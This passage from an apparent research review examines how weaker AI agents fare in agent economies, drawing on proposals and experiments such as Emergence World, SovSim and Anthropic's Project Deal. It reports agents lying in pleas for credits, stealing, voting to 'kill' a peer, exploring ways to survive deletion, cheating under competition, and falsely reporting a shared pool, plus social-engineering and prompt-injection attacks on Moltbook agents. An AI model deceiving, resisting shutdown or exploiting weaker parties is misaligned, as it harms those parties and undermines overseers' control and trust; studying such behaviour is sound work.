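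A real option to leave can protect a weaker party better than the guaranteed minimum does. Suppose an outside supplier would sell the bakery 9 units a day for the same money, and switching would be as bad as losing 1 unit a day. The owner's agent can't push the bakery below 8 units without losing it as a customer. But if switching were as bad as losing 5 units, leaving would be worth only 4, and the option would add nothing to the guaranteed 6. The owner's agent could make switching this hard by keeping the only record of the bakery's good payment history. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose digital identities and signed credentials that an agent can take from one platform to another.

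Shared access to information helps the bakery tell a shortage from an abuse. If it receives 8 units and the owner's agent blames a cloudy day, a public log of the total supply and every tenant's share would show whether others lost power too. The log should expose what the powerful agent does but keep weaker agents' limits private, because an agent that knew the bakery's budget could charge all of it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets an agent prove it has enough money for a purchase without revealing how much it has.

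The tenants also need to be able to form coalitions. Suppose the owner gains 2 points a day by cutting the bakery's power, and loses half a point for each tenant that stops buying its other services in protest. The owner still comes out ahead if only the bakery protests, but with five tenants protesting it loses 2.5 points, more than it gains from the cut. To coordinate, the tenants need a channel that the owner's agent can't read or close, and some reason to take part, such as the risk of being cut next. The guaranteed minimum also helps, because a tenant that could lose all its power would be unlikely to join.

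But sellers can use such a channel to fix prices, and they may not need one. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which language-model agents running rival firms divided up markets without talking to each other. A rule on coalitions would have to let tenants resist a cut but stop suppliers from exploiting their customers. Designers could ask whether a group is defending its members against someone's power or using its own power against outsiders, though some groups will do both.

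Finally, agents must be able to challenge the enforcer. If a referee agent freezes the bakery's account because it suspects the bakery of tampering with a meter, the bakery should be able to appeal to somebody the referee didn't choose, and keep its 6 units while it waits. The tenants should be able to see the referee's past decisions and replace the referee. *Governance by Design* (2026), a plan for institutions among agents on the internet, assigns appeals and a record of precedents to a judicial body, because wrongly punished agents would otherwise have no recourse. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), contracts enforced by software restrict the governing agents themselves to a fixed set of operations.

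### Proposals for agent economies

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want to give people equal bargaining power even when their agents are unequal. They adapt an idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user would start with the same amount of a virtual currency, and the users' agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power and access to data. The result is fair if it passes Dworkin's "envy test", meaning that no user would prefer another's resources and leftover currency to their own.

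Equal money does not guarantee that result. Suppose the bakery and a café each get 100 credits, and both want the same amount of power before dawn. The café's more capable agent notices that prices dip at midnight and pays 60, while the bakery's agent pays 100. Both get the power, but the café has 40 credits left, so the bakery would rather have what the café has. Tomašev and colleagues accept that more capable agents may bid better and may get more out of the same resources. The auction would also leave out people who have no agent or don't want one to bid for them.

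They also worry that rich users will buy better agents, then use the extra money those agents earn to buy still better ones. Fresh, equal allowances of credits could slow this down, but only if users can't freely trade credits for ordinary money. Otherwise a rich tenant could buy the bakery's credits.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems legal rights in order to protect people. They expect that human-level AI systems will by default have goals that people don't want. In their models, people and such systems are in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. According to *Beyond Control*, a summary of the argument, a bare agreement to keep the peace would hold only under narrow assumptions, and a slight shift in the balance of power could end it.

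Salib and Goldstein would therefore give these systems rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for certain harms, as companies can. Both sides could then gain from trade, and each would lose those gains by destroying the other. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little by comparison.

The same rights to make contracts, own property and sue could make a weaker agent harder to dominate. If it had a contract for 10 units a day, it could sue if it received less. If it owned its savings, nobody could confiscate them, and it could afford to leave. The bakery's agent hardly needs such rights, because the bakery already has them, but an agent that acts for nobody would need its own. A right to make contracts would still be useless to an agent with nothing to sell, like Yoshida and Man's Partner. But the same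 property rights would also let the most capable agents grow richer and harder to restrain.

Ruan and Zhang, of the NetX Foundation, divide power among agents, software and people. Agents vote on the rules for their work and write them as smart contracts, programs on a public blockchain that carry out their own terms. Software does the work within those contracts. People judge disputes and set the rules for evaluating agents, such as how fast reputations change and how much money an agent must put at risk to take part. Every agent has a human owner who bears the penalties for what it does. Ruan and Zhang reason that anyone can read the resulting contract, even though nobody can see why an agent voted as it did.

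They argue that if each agent answers to its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the whole society will act as people intend. This is less reassuring for a minority, because nine agents could serve their owners faithfully by voting to take the tenth tenant's power. A high minimum stake could also keep the poorest agents out.

Much of this work is still at the design stage, but Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, compared seven historical political institutions as ways of organising language-model agents. They found that the choice of institution strongly affected how well a group did its tasks, though a group can perform well while treating its weakest member badly. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), which treats a building as a society of negotiating agents, argues that recent designs no longer draw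 on older research on software agents, which produced proofs about when agents gain nothing by cheating and which combinations of goals no set of rules can achieve.

### Who would control the rules

If agents vote on the rules, the strong may win. Suppose 40% of voters back a rule that favours strong agents, while the other 60% split evenly between two rules that would protect the weak. If the rule with the most votes wins, the 40% get their way, even though everyone else ranks their rule last. In Ruan and Zhang's system, voters rank all the options, and any option that would beat each of the others one to one wins. Here, either protective rule would beat the strong agents' rule by 60 to 40. They cite a survey of 52 systems of language-model agents, in which 68% used a dictator or simple plurality voting and none used a method of this kind. They add that the main tests of such methods used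 agents that voted sincerely, whereas agents trying to control the rules would not.

A better voting method doesn't help voters who can't understand what they are voting on. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers an AI far more capable than the people it helps to govern. Republican political theorists usually answer domination by reforming institutions, but that answer "loses its target" when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself. Rost also argues that the usual safeguards would fail together. People can normally judge an official's results even if they can't follow the official's reasons, but if the gap is wide enough, they can do neither and can't tell which decisions to contest.

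One partial reply is to have several very capable agents check one another, which Rost thinks might help but leaves for separate treatment. The agents would have to remain rivals, though they could gain more by combining against everyone else. Another reply is that some of the six requirements demand very little understanding from the weak. As long as someone protects it, a simple meter can show whether the bakery received its 6 units, however clever the owner's agent is. Judging whether a new pricing rule is fair takes much more understanding. The wider the gap in ability, the more the weak should rely on minimums and fixed limits rather than on their ability to argue.

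Whoever enforces the rules may also come to dominate others. Domination persisted in Boehm's bands, where, as P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation* quotes him, "the rank and file itself manages to dominate". Nine tenants who can restrain the owner's agent can also join together against the bakery. Some critics of Pettit conclude that, by his definition, everyone is always dominated by everyone else, because any large enough group could interfere at will if its members agreed to.

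Republicans can answer that power is harder to abuse when parties with different interests share it than when one party holds it all. A referee is less dangerous if it needs a second party's approval, publishes its decisions and can be removed. These checks reduce the risk of abuse, but the group keeps its power. Republicans have traditionally added that freedom also requires civic virtue, a disposition among citizens not to abuse their shared power and to resist those who do. Rules would then make the weak less dependent on any one agent's goodwill, but the weak would still need some goodwill from the group.

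Unlike human voters, agents can be copied. If each agent in the building has one vote, a tenant that starts ten copies of its agent will control 11 of the 20 votes. Giving votes in proportion to money would stop this, but the rich would then control the rules. Tomašev and colleagues discuss using proof of personhood to distribute currency and other benefits. A user shows that an account belongs to a unique human, for instance through an iris scan or a network of people who vouch for one another. Votes could be given out the same way, one per person, no matter how many agents each person runs. But people could sell their votes, and an agent that acts for no one would have no vote.

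### Agents that cannot make a claim

Rules tend to serve those who can use them. To appeal, an agent must notice a harm, connect it to a rule and argue its case while it still has the resources. Few people with the weaker agent in Anthropic's market would have thought to appeal, and a switched-off agent in the energy economy could not have appealed at all.

Designers can reduce this problem by making protection automatic. If software delivers the minimum every morning, the bakery doesn't have to ask for it. Monitors can look for unusual losses without waiting for a complaint. Tomašev and colleagues propose a first layer of automated overseers that flag suspicious activity, a second that can freeze accounts or transactions while it gathers evidence, and human experts for the hardest cases. An advocate could also bring claims for agents that can't bring their own, as a guardian does for a child.

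Each of these still depends on somebody including the helpless agent when the rules are written. Ostrom's principle that those affected should have a say does not help an agent that can't speak or vote. If the agent acts for a person, that person can demand a guaranteed minimum and an advocate for the agent. But if it acts for nobody, it will be protected only if others who gain nothing from protecting it care enough to write the rule.

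## Whether norms learned from people survive when agents live together

Agents that run on language models may be the best placed to care about a helpless agent, because they learn from human writing about generosity and developers usually train them further to be helpful and fair. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) observes that agents got words such as "team", "commitment" and "sacrifice" from their training data. These agents only need to keep whatever care they have, rather than evolve it or work it out from self-interest.

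Several things could weaken norms learned from people. Scarcity makes each act of help a greater sacrifice, selection can remove the agents that give most, and living among agents that threaten and steal fills an agent's memory with that behavior.

An agent's norms come partly from its weights, the numbers set by training, and partly from its instructions, its own notes and the messages it receives. In the experiments described here, the weights stay fixed while the agents live together, so an agent that grows harsher has reacted to something it has read or experienced since it started. An agent's behaviour can change within days without retraining, but wiping its notes might restore its earlier behaviour.

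### Strategies passed between generations

Edward Hughes, who had earlier given learning agents a dislike of inequality, tested selection with Aron Vallinder in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Each society had 12 agents, which started with 10 units each and played a version of the donor game. A donor could give away any part of its units, and the recipient got twice that amount. Donors knew how their recipients had recently treated others. The richer half survived each generation, and newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The process ran for ten generations.

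Suppose every agent has 10 units and gives half to another agent, and each gift doubles in value when it is received. Each agent keeps 5 and gets 10, so it ends with 15. An agent that receives but never gives ends with 20, which makes it likely to survive and have its strategy copied. If donors check its record and give it nothing, as in other models of indirect reciprocity, it stays at 10 and probably drops out.

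The results differed widely between models. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up richer than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those of GPT-4o. When Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend units to take units away from others, only the Claude societies used this option to increase their wealth further. Results also varied between runs of the same model, which suggests that small early differences matter.

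Newer models have replaced all three, so the ranking is out of date. But all three had learned from a great deal of human writing and still passed on very different habits, so exposure to human norms is evidently not enough to determine what a society of agents will do. The game tests whether agents keep reciprocating, not whether they care about each other, since every recipient could later become a donor.

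Habits can last much longer than ten generations. In TerraLingua, a simulated world described by Cognizant (2026), one agent with no personality instructions began writing poems. The habit spread through about 28 generations of its descendants, which together wrote nearly 6,000 poems. Selection would be more likely to eliminate a habit of feeding helpless neighbours, because each gift would leave the giver with less.

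### Individual comfort and the common good

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, put more than 200 agents in a simulated city and let them move house. The simulation is a variant of Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods form, and an agent's own comfort can conflict with the comfort of the whole city.

A small example shows how the two can conflict. Suppose each resident of a district gets 2 points for every resident there, up to 10 points with five residents. Each resident beyond the fifth lowers the score of everyone in the district by 1 point. An agent that shares a district with one neighbour gets 4 points. If it moves to a district of five, it gets 9, a gain of 5. But the five residents there lose 1 point each and its old neighbour drops from 4 to 2, so the city as a whole loses 2 points.

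Li, Jia and Zhao found that some models, which they call "adaptive egoists", put their own comfort first but became noticeably more altruistic when a public message board let norms form. Others, the "altruistic optimizers", consistently chose what was best for the city, even when it left them worse off. So some models seem to care about the group from the start, while others learn to from their neighbours and might lose that concern among different neighbours.

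However, an agent that cares about the total can still leave the weak worse off. In the example, suppose the agent can instead move to a district of four. It gains 6 points, its four new neighbours gain 2 each, and the neighbour left behind again loses 2. The city's total rises by 12 points, so an altruistic optimizer would move and leave the worst-off resident alone with 2 points.

### Five towns of ten agents

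In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) tested agents that faced scarcity while living together. They ran five simulated towns for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four towns used one model each, and the fifth mixed all four models. Agents constantly lost energy and died if they ran out. Recharging used credits. Each agent started with three and could earn more by presenting its recent work to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. Agents could also give credits away or steal them. A town could pass a law or permanently remove an agent if 70% of its members voted for it.

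An agent that couldn't produce work worth voting for would run out of credits and then depend on gifts. The town's founding constitution didn't guarantee such an agent equality, which it described as "not an inherent right, but a status maintained through active contribution".

The outcomes were far apart. The crime counts for the single-model towns come from the company's own account, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*.

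| Town | Alive after 15 days | Recorded crimes | Credits passed between agents, per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 1.40 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within about 4 days) | 183 | Not calculated |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | Not calculated |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 in the paper, 352 in the company's account | 4.44 |

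Low crime did not ensure survival. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly harmed anyone, but they all died because they didn't do what they needed to do to stay alive. All the Gemini agents survived, despite committing hundreds of crimes. Agents can therefore follow a norm against harming their neighbours without following the much stronger norm of keeping them alive.

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found the broad pattern consistent, but the detailed figures come from one run of each. They used small, cheap models rather than the developers' best, and they gave agents reasons to fight. They told the "conflict mediator" to create productive conflict, including physical confrontations, and the intelligence specialist to take what it could. Every agent learned from its instructions that punching others would raise its influence, but also that violence was a crime. The Claude agents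 kept the peace despite this, which makes their record more impressive. The Grok agents' violence is harder to interpret, since it may partly reflect the roles they were given.

The company also has a commercial interest. Emergence is a startup that helps small businesses build AI applications (Barkley, 2026, *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*), and its account of the towns ends with a call for formally verified safety systems. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but researchers without a commercial interest should repeat the experiment.

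### Whether anyone fed the dying

Akkil and colleagues counted deaths and crimes but not rescues. The closest figure they give is the number of credits that agents voluntarily transferred to one another. Agents in the mixed town transferred more than five times as many per day as agents in the Claude town. Yet seven agents in the mixed town died, and credits were spread more unequally among its survivors than in the other two towns that had survivors. A transfer might have been a gift to a starving neighbour or payment for a favour. Because the researchers released their logs, someone could match each transfer to the recipient's energy at the time and count how many kept an agent alive.

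Some agents lied when they begged, telling one neighbour after another that they had no credits left and would shut down when the town's records showed that they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed the most such claims in the Claude town, even though it had no crimes. They counted 18 there, seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. These counts overstate the number of separate lies, since a plea sent to five neighbours counts five times.

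False pleas are a particular danger to the weak because they make other agents less likely to trust a real one. Suppose an agent thinks saving a neighbour is worth 5 credits and the neighbour asks for 1. The agent should give as long as at least one plea in five is true. If fewer are true, even a caring agent does better to ignore every plea, including the real ones. Each agent's instructions listed the other residents with a rough band for their credits, so a caring agent that checked the bands could have caught many of the lies.

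The peaceful Claude town also passed a law that could hurt its weakest members. On the first day, Flora, whose role was to make inaction expensive, proposed taking credits from "stagnant" agents and redistributing them, and the town adopted the proposal. Over the 15 days, 98% of the votes on all proposals were in favour. All ten agents survived, so the tax evidently killed no one, but it didn't distinguish agents that were unable to work from those that were unwilling.

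In the mixed town, some of the most caring gestures went to agents that could not benefit from them. Lovely, one of the town's two Claude agents, laid 47 bricks in a monument to the dead. Lovely and Kade, the other Claude agent, published a letter welcoming an expected resident called Lux, who never arrived. The letter praised Lux for making the group more resilient to failures, which is a reason to want a useful colleague. These gestures show how much caring behaviour agents can produce without raising any agent's energy, but they don't show that Lovely or Kade would have let a living neighbour starve.

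Agents can also lose patience with a struggling peer. Shaastra, a science magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, describes an incident in AI Village, a project in which 15 agents were testing a video game they had built. When an agent called GPT couldn't get past a level, another called DeepSeek appointed itself taskmaster and demanded a status report every 30 seconds. This is a single anecdote, but agents that work together will regularly encounter peers that are weaker at a shared task.

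### What bad company changed

Emergence AI writes that Claude agents, peaceful on their own, "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The paper's figures support a milder claim. The two Claude agents took 8,168 actions and committed three offences, all by one agent, Kade. Flora, an agent running on Gemini in this town, had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice.

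Those three offences make up one episode in Kade's 4,122 actions. At that rate, we would expect fewer than half an episode in the 1,826 actions Kade took in the Claude town, so its clean record there is not surprising. The comparison therefore can't show that bad company made Kade more inclined to offend. Kade's behaviour also looks more like tit for tat than a loss of moral standards, because its only victim was the agent that had attacked it. The town never tested whether Kade would have robbed a weaker neighbour that had done nothing to it.

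The biggest change in the mixed town was an improvement in the Grok agents, which broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions there, compared with 4.6% when they lived only with each other. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the more law-abiding agents around them restrained them. Retaliation may also explain part of the difference. In the Grok town, one agent punched another within hours of the start, the other punched back in the same minute, and within 90 minutes the fighting had spread to threats and theft. A punch may be less likely to start a feud in a town where most agents don't hit back.

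Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes the paper counted in the mixed town. The other eight agents committed 21 between them, even though they lived alongside Flora and Mira, who kept attacking people and burning buildings.

Competition may spread bad behaviour among agents more effectively than being around badly behaved agents does. In a DeepMind experiment described by Import AI (2026), agents that were reluctant at first adopted a method of cheating under competitive pressure.

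Emergence released a sequel, Emergence World 2, in September 2026. According to Barkley, its seven worlds ran for 16 days, and the researchers introduced shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Agents also explored ways to survive deletion when they believed humans might end the experiment.

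Agents can vote this way and still hold their norm against harming the innocent, since they may only have to believe that the victim is guilty or dangerous. The more strongly agents care about the group, the more readily they might remove a member they think threatens it. This puts a weaker agent at risk if it can't argue its case or has few friends to check the rumour. Better treatment of the weak would depend on agents routinely checking rumours more carefully, as well as on more sympathy.

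Agents in the same experiment used a good deal of moral language. Antena 3's *Demuraj plus memorie orală egal un ventil*, a Romanian news report that relays an account in The Guardian, reports that agents running on Mistral's models used the phrase "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times. They used it to remind one another that their actions were on record. The phrase could restrain agents that expect others to check the record, but its frequent use alone doesn't show that any agent checked it or behaved better after hearing the phrase.

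### Emotional support on Moltbook

Hundreds of thousands of agents joined Moltbook, a social network only for agents, in early 2026. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) notes that studies of Moltbook reach opposite conclusions about whether anything is really happening there. It argues that agents can reproduce the surface of a human society without its substance.

Researchers followed 27,269 Moltbook agents over nine days. Within days, the agents had set up what looked like human institutions, including a religion with five tenets and a lobster god. But reciprocity between agents was only 4.1%, and 88.8% of comments were shallow. The agents that talked most about consciousness interacted least. The researchers described the interaction as structurally hollow and asked whether the agents were coordinating or only reproducing patterns from their training.

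These figures give good reason to distrust supportive talk. If one agent writes that its owner is about to shut it down and another replies "I'm here for you", the second agent has written a few words and committed itself to nothing. With so little reciprocity, the two will probably not speak again. To count as support, the reply would have to lead to something, such as useful advice, a donation of computing time or a return to see how things turned out.

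Low reciprocity is not evidence that agents don't care about each other. Care for an agent that can't repay is one-sided by definition, so a network of selfless helpers could also have few returned links. An agent may also fail to reply because it never saw the message. A better measure would track whether an agent in trouble ended up better off.

Moltbook also shows how attackers can exploit an agent's helpfulness. Of the attacks the researchers found, 31.9% used social engineering (manipulating the target into doing what the attacker wants), while only 3.7% used conventional prompt injection (hiding instructions in text the agent will read). Attack posts got six times the score of ordinary posts and about twice as many comments. If an agent's notes record a few sad stories that turned out to be attacks, it may learn to ignore the next sad story.

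*The Crowd in the Machine* suggests that societies of agents may work when their members are under pressure and be hollow when they aren't. Agents chatting at leisure don't need to rely on one another, so what they say is never tested. This fits Moltbook, but pressure alone doesn't make agents help one another. In Silo-Bench, an experiment cited in the same work, agents had every reason to coordinate and still failed to combine what they knew.

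### Telling lasting care from caring language

To test whether an agent cares about others or only imitates caring language, researchers could start by removing pleas for help, which may only prompt a model to continue a familiar story. If a dying neighbour's need appears only as a falling number in a log, an agent that cares should still notice and act, but an imitator may not, because the log has no words to prompt a kind reply.

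Researchers could also measure how much an agent will give up to help another. Suppose it gives up 1 credit when a helpless neighbour would gain 4, but refuses when the neighbour would gain only 3. In the reward-sharing formula, it gives the neighbour's gain between 0.25 and 0.33 of the weight it gives its own. They could take this measurement on the first day and again after two weeks of shortage, after time spent among thieves, or after several generations in which the richest agents' strategies spread. If the weight holds steady, the inherited norm has survived that pressure. If it falls towards zero, the norm has been lost, even if the agent still writes sympathetic messages.

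The test measures care only if the neighbour has nothing to offer, now or later, and no other agent can see the gift. The researchers should also avoid telling agents to look after the group, because a one-sentence instruction to do so was enough to start the donations in Hansen and colleagues' energy economy.

An agent's memory makes it harder to tell whether the norms it learned from people have lasted. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* quotes an agent in AI Village running on DeepSeek-V3.2: "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it." In Emergence World, agents could add and delete core beliefs in a section called the "soul", which overrode everything else they had read. An agent that helps the weak only because of a note in its memory will stop if the note disappears. Researchers could delete or reverse the notes and see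 whether the help continues. If it does, the disposition to help probably comes from training and should be present in every copy of the model.

An agent could pass all these tests and still be imitating people, since language models learned nearly everything they do by imitation. For a neighbour that is about to run out of energy, this matters only if the imitation fails in a situation the tests didn't cover. It is most likely to fail in situations that few people have written about, such as deciding whether to spend credits on restoring a deleted agent from a backup when nobody else remembers it.

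## How agents behave when they hold the advantage

Any norms a stronger agent has learned from people matter most to a weaker one when the stronger agent could safely ignore them. An agent can have an advantage because the rules give it authority over others or because it is more skilled at dealing with them. Experimenters have given agents one advantage without the other, making it easier to see how each affects the weaker side.

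### A king, three peasants and a shared pool

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, published in May 2026, Abhilekh Borah tested authority with a simulation called SovSim, which builds on earlier experiments in which equal agents shared a resource. Four copies of one language model share a pool worth $120. They take money out in each of up to 12 rounds, and whatever they leave then doubles, up to the original $120. If they leave less than $12, the pool is gone for good. In each round, an agent scores

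$$\frac{\text{amount it takes}}{3} + \frac{\text{amount everyone leaves}}{4}$$

An agent that takes $12 more gains 4 points from the first part and loses 3 from the second, for a net gain of 1 point. Each of the other three agents loses 3 points.

The simulation has four versions. In the equal game, all four agents choose at the same time, and none can take more than $30. In the boss game, one agent chooses after seeing what the others took, but it has the same $30 limit. In the king game, the last agent can take everything the three "peasants" leave in the pool. In the lying-king game, the king also announces the size of the pool, and the peasants can't see the true figure.

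| Model | Equal | Boss | King | Lying king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 11.6 |
| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 12.0 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
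| Mistral Large 3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The figures are the average number of rounds the pool lasted. Ten of the eleven models kept the pool going to the end in every run of the equal game. In the game with a king, only GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash did so, and seven models never reached the last round.

The word "king" might have prompted the models to act out a familiar story about tyrants. Borah checked this by calling the agents A to D instead, and the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed.

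### Greed and poor foresight

A selfish king has good reason to protect the pool. Suppose each peasant takes $15, which leaves $75. If the king also takes $15, the remaining $60 doubles back to $120, and the king scores 5 + 15 = 20 points, or 240 over 12 rounds. A king that takes all $75 at once scores 25 points and nothing afterward. As long as the peasants keep taking $15, the king scores the most by taking $15 for 11 rounds and emptying the pool in the twelfth, for a total of 245.

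A king that destroys the pool in the first round therefore acts against its own long-term interest as well as the peasants'. When GPT-4o-mini played the king with $78 in the pool, it calculated that taking $72 would score 25.5 points and described this as a good balance. That left $6, too little for the pool to recover. The same model answered all 50 questions correctly when Borah tested it separately on how much an agent could take without shrinking the pool, but it didn't apply that calculation when choosing as king.

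The peasants did damage too. In one game, o3's peasants reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so each took the full $30. That left $30 in the pool, which could only have recovered to $60 even if the king had taken nothing. The king's power harmed the group before the king used it. Measuring only how much the king took would miss this harm, which is a good reason to count domination as a problem in its own right.

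With Gemini 3.1 Flash, the king held back and left more for the peasants. In every round, each peasant took more than an equal share of what the pool could replace. The king exceeded that share in only one of 12 rounds, and the pool survived.

### GPT-4o's last round

GPT-4o, playing the king, held back for most of the game. In one run, it took nothing in the first round, and its stated reason was to encourage the peasants to take sustainable amounts. The peasants took $12 each. For 11 rounds, a king that cared about the peasants and a selfish king with good foresight could behave in much the same way.

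The last round distinguishes self-interested restraint from concern for the peasants, because a selfish king has no later rounds to save for. GPT-4o's king took about $15 in round 11 and about $75 in round 12, reasoning that there was "no need to consider sustainability or regeneration". Compared with taking nothing, this raised its own score by 6.25 points and lowered each peasant's by 18.75. A king that gave each peasant's score more than one ninth as much weight as its own would have left the money in the pool. The earlier restraint helped the peasants, but the king seems to have been preserving money it expected to use later.

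People may be more restrained in that position. SovSim copies a laboratory game in which 19 people each played the king for a single round. Borah reports that they took $18.16 on average and compares this with the $17.40 that GPT-4o's king took in its first round. The model's last round, in which it took about four times as much, is a better comparison because a person who plays only once also has no later rounds to consider. How generous the people were also depends on how much their peasants had left them.

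### A limit on the king, and a licence to lie

The experiment's closest thing to a remedy is the boss game, in which the boss is a king with a $30 limit. Across the six models that Borah analysed most closely, the pool lasted an average of 4.5 rounds with a king and 8.2 with a boss. With GPT-5, it lasted 3.8 rounds with a king and the full 12 with a boss. The limit changed only what the strongest agent could do, so it could work whether that agent was selfish or short-sighted.

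However, the limit did not make the shares equal. GPT-5's boss took about $30 in each round, and the workers kept the pool from running out by taking only about $9 each. That leaves $63 in the pool, so the boss scores about 25.8 points a round and each worker about 18.8. Rachum's identical learners also settled into stable rankings with unequal rewards, but in SovSim the top position was assigned in advance by the rules.

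The lying king was told that its announcement need not be true, which came close to inviting it to lie. Across the same six models, kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated the pool so that the peasants would take less and leave more. This had no detectable effect on how long the pool lasted, but the king's share of what the peasants left rose from 56% to 65%. With Gemini 3.1 Flash, which was not part of that analysis, the pool lasted three rounds instead of 12.

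A king can report a false figure for reasons other than greed. In one game, o3's king announced $80 when the pool held $120, then took nothing, to preserve the pool. The peasants still depended entirely on what the king chose to tell them.

Each result comes from only five runs. The models always chose their most likely next word, so the five runs were very similar and sometimes gave identical figures. When Borah allowed more randomness, GPT-4o's king kept the pool going in four runs out of five instead of all five. The agents could not talk to one another, punish anyone or form a coalition, so the experiment shows what unchecked authority does but gives little evidence of how well the weak might resist it.

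### When a better agent bargains for someone else

All four agents in a SovSim game run on the same model, so the king has more power than the peasants but no more skill. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, published in April 2026, every agent instead had the same rights, but some ran on a better model.

The 69 employees' agents each had $100 to spend and bargained without consulting their owners. Anthropic ran two markets that mixed Opus 4.5 with the smaller Haiku 4.5 and two in which everyone had Opus. Only deals from one all-Opus market led to a real exchange of goods.

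The better model helped both sellers and buyers. Comparing items that sold in more than one market, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are not trivial, since prices averaged around $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals.

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. By then, participants had seen the results of all four markets, but not which model had acted for them. They may have missed the disadvantage partly because the loss was spread across several deals for unrelated items, such as a snowboard, books and a bag of ping-pong balls. People made between five and six deals each per market, so at roughly $2.50 a deal, someone with Haiku lost about $14 on prices.

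A weaker agent can lose money in a trade even if no agent intends harm. When Opus was selling a lab-grown ruby, it asked for $60, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. When Haiku was selling the same ruby, it asked for $40 and let a buyer bargain it down to $35. Two thirds of the $30 gap was already in the asking prices, before any buyer had made an offer. Searching the buyer's reasoning for a plan to exploit a weaker agent might therefore reveal nothing, and comparing prices for similar goods would be a much more reliable way to detect the loss.

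How people told their agents to behave also made little difference. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave these instructions did get about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Anthropic didn't test whether telling a strong agent to go easy on weaker ones would help, but these results give little reason to expect a large effect.

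### Bargaining between many models

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found a more complicated pattern than the Claude market, which might suggest that the more capable agent always gets the better deal. The study ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each negotiation, a seller makes goods for $30 apiece and a buyer resells them for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. The two have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment.

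Some weak agents lost money even when they weren't facing a stronger one. The researchers first paired each model with a copy of itself and told both agents to refuse any deal that would lose them money. GPT-4o-mini agents made such deals in 36% of their negotiations, and Qwen2.5-14B agents in 20%. The three flagship models never did. An owner could prevent most of these losses with a small program that calculates the expected profit before the agent may accept a deal.

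When two models from the same company bargained, the more capable one took more of the joint gain. The smaller GPT-5-mini got 35% when it bought from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52% when it bought from GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 did better as a seller partly by holding out longer.

When agents from different companies traded, capability was a poor predictor of which one gained more. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the other two flagships. As a buyer, it took 91% from a copy of itself, but this reflected the copy's generosity as a seller and not necessarily its own skill at buying. Buyers from other companies could take advantage of the same generosity. A highly capable agent can therefore still be the weaker party because of a habit its owner may never have noticed.

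### The value of being able to wait

The discount factors in the agents' instructions had the strongest influence on how they split the gain. Liang and Xu told each agent both factors, $\delta_B$ for the buyer and $\delta_S$ for the seller, which give the fraction of a deal's value left to each side after another round of delay. A side with a factor of 0.9 loses 10% of the value each round and can wait fairly comfortably, but a side with 0.4 loses 60%.

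The economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how two fully rational agents would divide a known gain in this situation. Whoever makes an offer has to leave the other side as much as it could get by refusing and making the next offer. Let $x$ be the buyer's share when the buyer makes the offer, and $y$ the seller's share when the seller does. Then

$$x = 1 - \delta_S\,y, \qquad y = 1 - \delta_B\,x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{1-\delta_S}{1-\delta_B\delta_S}$$

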